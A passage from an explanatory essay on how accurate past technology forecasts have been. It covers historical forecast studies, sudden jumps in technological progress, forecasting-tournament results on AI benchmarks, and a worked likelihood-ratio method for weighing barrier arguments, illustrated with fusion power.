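| *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight judges gave it an average of 2 or better on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts that gave a year for an event | The event came within 30% of the forecast's time span, early or late | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
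| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements from five sources, one of them a novel | Ten experts judged that a tested system existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Differences in scoring may explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the weapon came fifteen years early and they allowed an error of only seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also counted a system once it had been tested, even if no army had bought it. They were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, and their judges were senior Army scientists, so they were assessing a kind of forecast their own organisation relies on. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*,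 repeated the 76% figure when they recommended long-term forecasting to NATO.

A critic who had answered "not by 2000" to every item on Kahn and Wiener's list would have been right about 55% of the time. Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far more confident than their results justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser considers, but doubts, a more modest reading in which each innovation had perhaps a 65–90% chance. Kahn and Wiener also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, at even odds "give or take a factor of five". That range goes up to 5 to 1, or 83%, so they presumably gave the items on the main list a higher chance than that.

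A critic could have done better by considering which field each forecast was about. According to Kott and Perconti, about 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications came true, but fewer than half of those in other fields did. Albright suggested that the falling cost of computing was already a steady trend in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference in their own data, where forecasts about gathering and processing information scored 87% and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. The economist Kay argued in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone projecting past progress forward from 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics.

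This suggests that a barrier argument deserves less weight when it is about software or electronics than when it is about buildings, engines or drugs. Advanced AI involves both kinds of technology, so a forecast that a model will pass a test resembles the computer forecasts that turned out right, while a forecast that robots will fill the world's factories is more like the forecasts about buildings, engines or drugs that turned out wrong.

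Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate how long something would take as to underestimate it. This counts against any general rule that experts are too timid or too hopeful. They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when.

Almost all the forecasts scored in these studies were predictions that something would arrive. This is a serious gap, because barrier arguments are predictions that something won't, and hardly anyone has collected and scored those. Kott and Perconti's list does include predictions that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available. They also describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care, in which half of the eighteen predictions were that something would not happen. Thirteen of the eighteen were right,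 but the sample is too small and the field too different to show how often critics of new technology are right.

Old forecasts are also hard to learn from in general. Many are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Most gave no probabilities, and a forecaster can get a high score by predicting easy things. Muehlhauser commissioned a further study of long-range forecasts from Mullins, published in 2018, and found its results hard to learn from for some of these reasons. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) probably describes part of the same research. The evaluators found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to assess, but checked only 1,055 against later evidence.

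### How often technology jumps ahead

The research group AI Impacts instead looked for sudden jumps in technological progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts a jump as large if it delivers at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate all at once. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events clearly produced a jump this large in at least one of the 38 trends the group studied.

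The atomic bomb is one of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Another case involves superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, or −243°C. In 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin. As with Rutherford's argument, an unexpected discovery overturned a barrier argument based on good physics.

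The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a large jump for another reason. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this made no difference to Atlantic crossing times until they had the range to fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump when missiles first had the range to cross an ocean.

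Some of the jumps had little practical effect. Brunel's ship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and never filled its holds. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later.

About 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. Grace treats this as an upper limit because the group chose many trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The average rate was about one jump per trend every thousand years, which would give a trend about a 2% chance of a jump over twenty years. A critic could cite this figure against predictions of a sudden leap, but a technology can change the world without one. Computer chips did so by doubling every two years, and computers' performance at chess improved so smoothly that a result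 four years ahead of the trend stands out.

Jumps may also be a sign of more fast progress to come. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

### Recent forecasts about AI

Forecasts with numbers and short deadlines are easier to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament for 169 subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of its 172 questions to be settled. Some of the largest errors were about AI and green technology:

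| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | Better than expected | 9.3% chance of this outcome | 21.4% |
| AI on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | Better than expected | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | Better than expected | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad | Happened in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
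| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 a kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 10,000 tonnes | 320,000 | 600,000 |

The superforecasters and the subject experts both underestimated AI and overestimated green technology. The experts were more optimistic about both, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on green technology. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The split between AI and green technology resembles the older one between computers and everything else.

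The AI results are good evidence that cautious forecasters expected too little from language models after 2022. They are weaker evidence than four separate surprises would be, because the same improvement in models caused all four. They also measure what models can do, not how much people use them or how they affect the economy.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no relation to forecasters' views about long-term risks, so being right about AI tests so far doesn't show whose views about the end of the century to trust.

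Later forecasts have been mixed. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people surveyed about 2025 were about right on test scores, underestimated revenue growth, and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for a hard programming test were low, but the panel disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected the best model to score at least 60% by 2030.

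Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that evidence can settle such disagreements. They argue that people's views about AI depend on their beliefs about history, such as whether innovations appear faster than new bottlenecks do. One of their examples suggests that evidence can settle more than they think. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth of internet use and predicted that it would level off at around 72% of people. In the United States the figure is now about 92%. Modis's broad theory of history may be impossible to test, but his numerical forecast could be tested and turned out to be wrong.

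### A worked example

Probability theory gives a way to decide how much a barrier argument should change a forecast. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and then reads a long list of barriers to it. Almost every new technology faces such a list. Say that there is an 80% chance of seeing one if the technology will arrive in time, and a 95% chance if it won't. The new forecast is

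(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 27%.

The list hardly changes the forecast. Suppose the forecaster instead reads about one specific barrier that engineers have measured, such as the leakage that stopped clock speeds from rising. If the chance of finding such a barrier is 20% when the technology will arrive in time and 80% when it won't, the forecast falls to about 10%.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the technology will arrive in time | Chance if it won't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
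|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general list of barriers | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 27% |
| A specific, measured barrier | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 10% |
| A specific barrier that may rest on a mistake | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 17% |

The last row is for critics like Bickerton and Campbell, whose calculations were specific but wrong. It uses an assumed one-in-three chance that the calculation contains this kind of mistake. If it does, the forecaster learns no more from the calculation than from a general list.

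The proves-too-much objection shows that a likelihood ratio is close to 1. If steamships, aeroplanes and vaccines all faced similar lists of barriers and still arrived, then such lists are common among successes and give little reason to doubt that a new technology will arrive. But even a ratio of exactly 1 would only leave the forecast where it started, at 30%.

To calculate the ratio, the forecaster needs to know how often technologies that arrived had faced such barriers, and how often technologies that failed or came late had faced them. The objection's successful test cases provide only the first figure.

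If a critic has measured two barriers that are independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.25, counting both lowers the forecast from 30% to less than 3%. But if both barriers have the same cause, as when chips are scarce and therefore expensive, the second adds little, and counting it in full repeats the mistake of treating related stages as independent.

### How to weigh a test case

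The following steps use fusion power as an example, again with invented numbers.

1. Write down the claim and the date. "A fusion plant will sell electricity to the grid by the end of 2035" is clear enough to score. "Fusion will work" is not, since some people would say that it already did in 2022.

2. Choose the test cases by a rule, before looking at how they turned out. The rule might be to include every new way of generating electricity for which a government built a test plant between 1950 and 1990. That brings in wind turbines, which succeeded, and plants that run on the warmth of tropical seas, which never became a major source of power. For other technologies, Kahn and Wiener's list is a useful source because they wrote it before anyone knew which items would succeed.

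3. Check parity for each barrier separately. The atomic bomb fails this check as a test case for fusion power, on both physics and price. Wind turbines can show how long it takes to bring down a cost, but not how long it takes to control a plasma.

4. Count the failures and the late arrivals as well as the successes. Suppose that ten cases pass the parity check, and that two of them reached the market within the time allowed. The starting forecast is then about 20%, though with only ten cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 50%. If there is a steady trend to extend, the forecaster should compare the result with that too.

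5. Adjust for evidence about this particular technology. Nobody has yet tested a reactor wall for years under the full bombardment of a fusion plant. If that gap is twice as likely when fusion is going to miss the date, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the forecast falls from 20% to about 11%. But if the ten test cases faced an equally serious barrier, the count already includes its effect, and the forecaster shouldn't subtract it again.

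If someone then cites the Manhattan Project, the forecast shouldn't change, because that case has already failed the parity check. A new case that passes the check should be counted, whether it was a success or a failure.

It also helps to have several people go through these steps separately and take the median of their answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical individual's.
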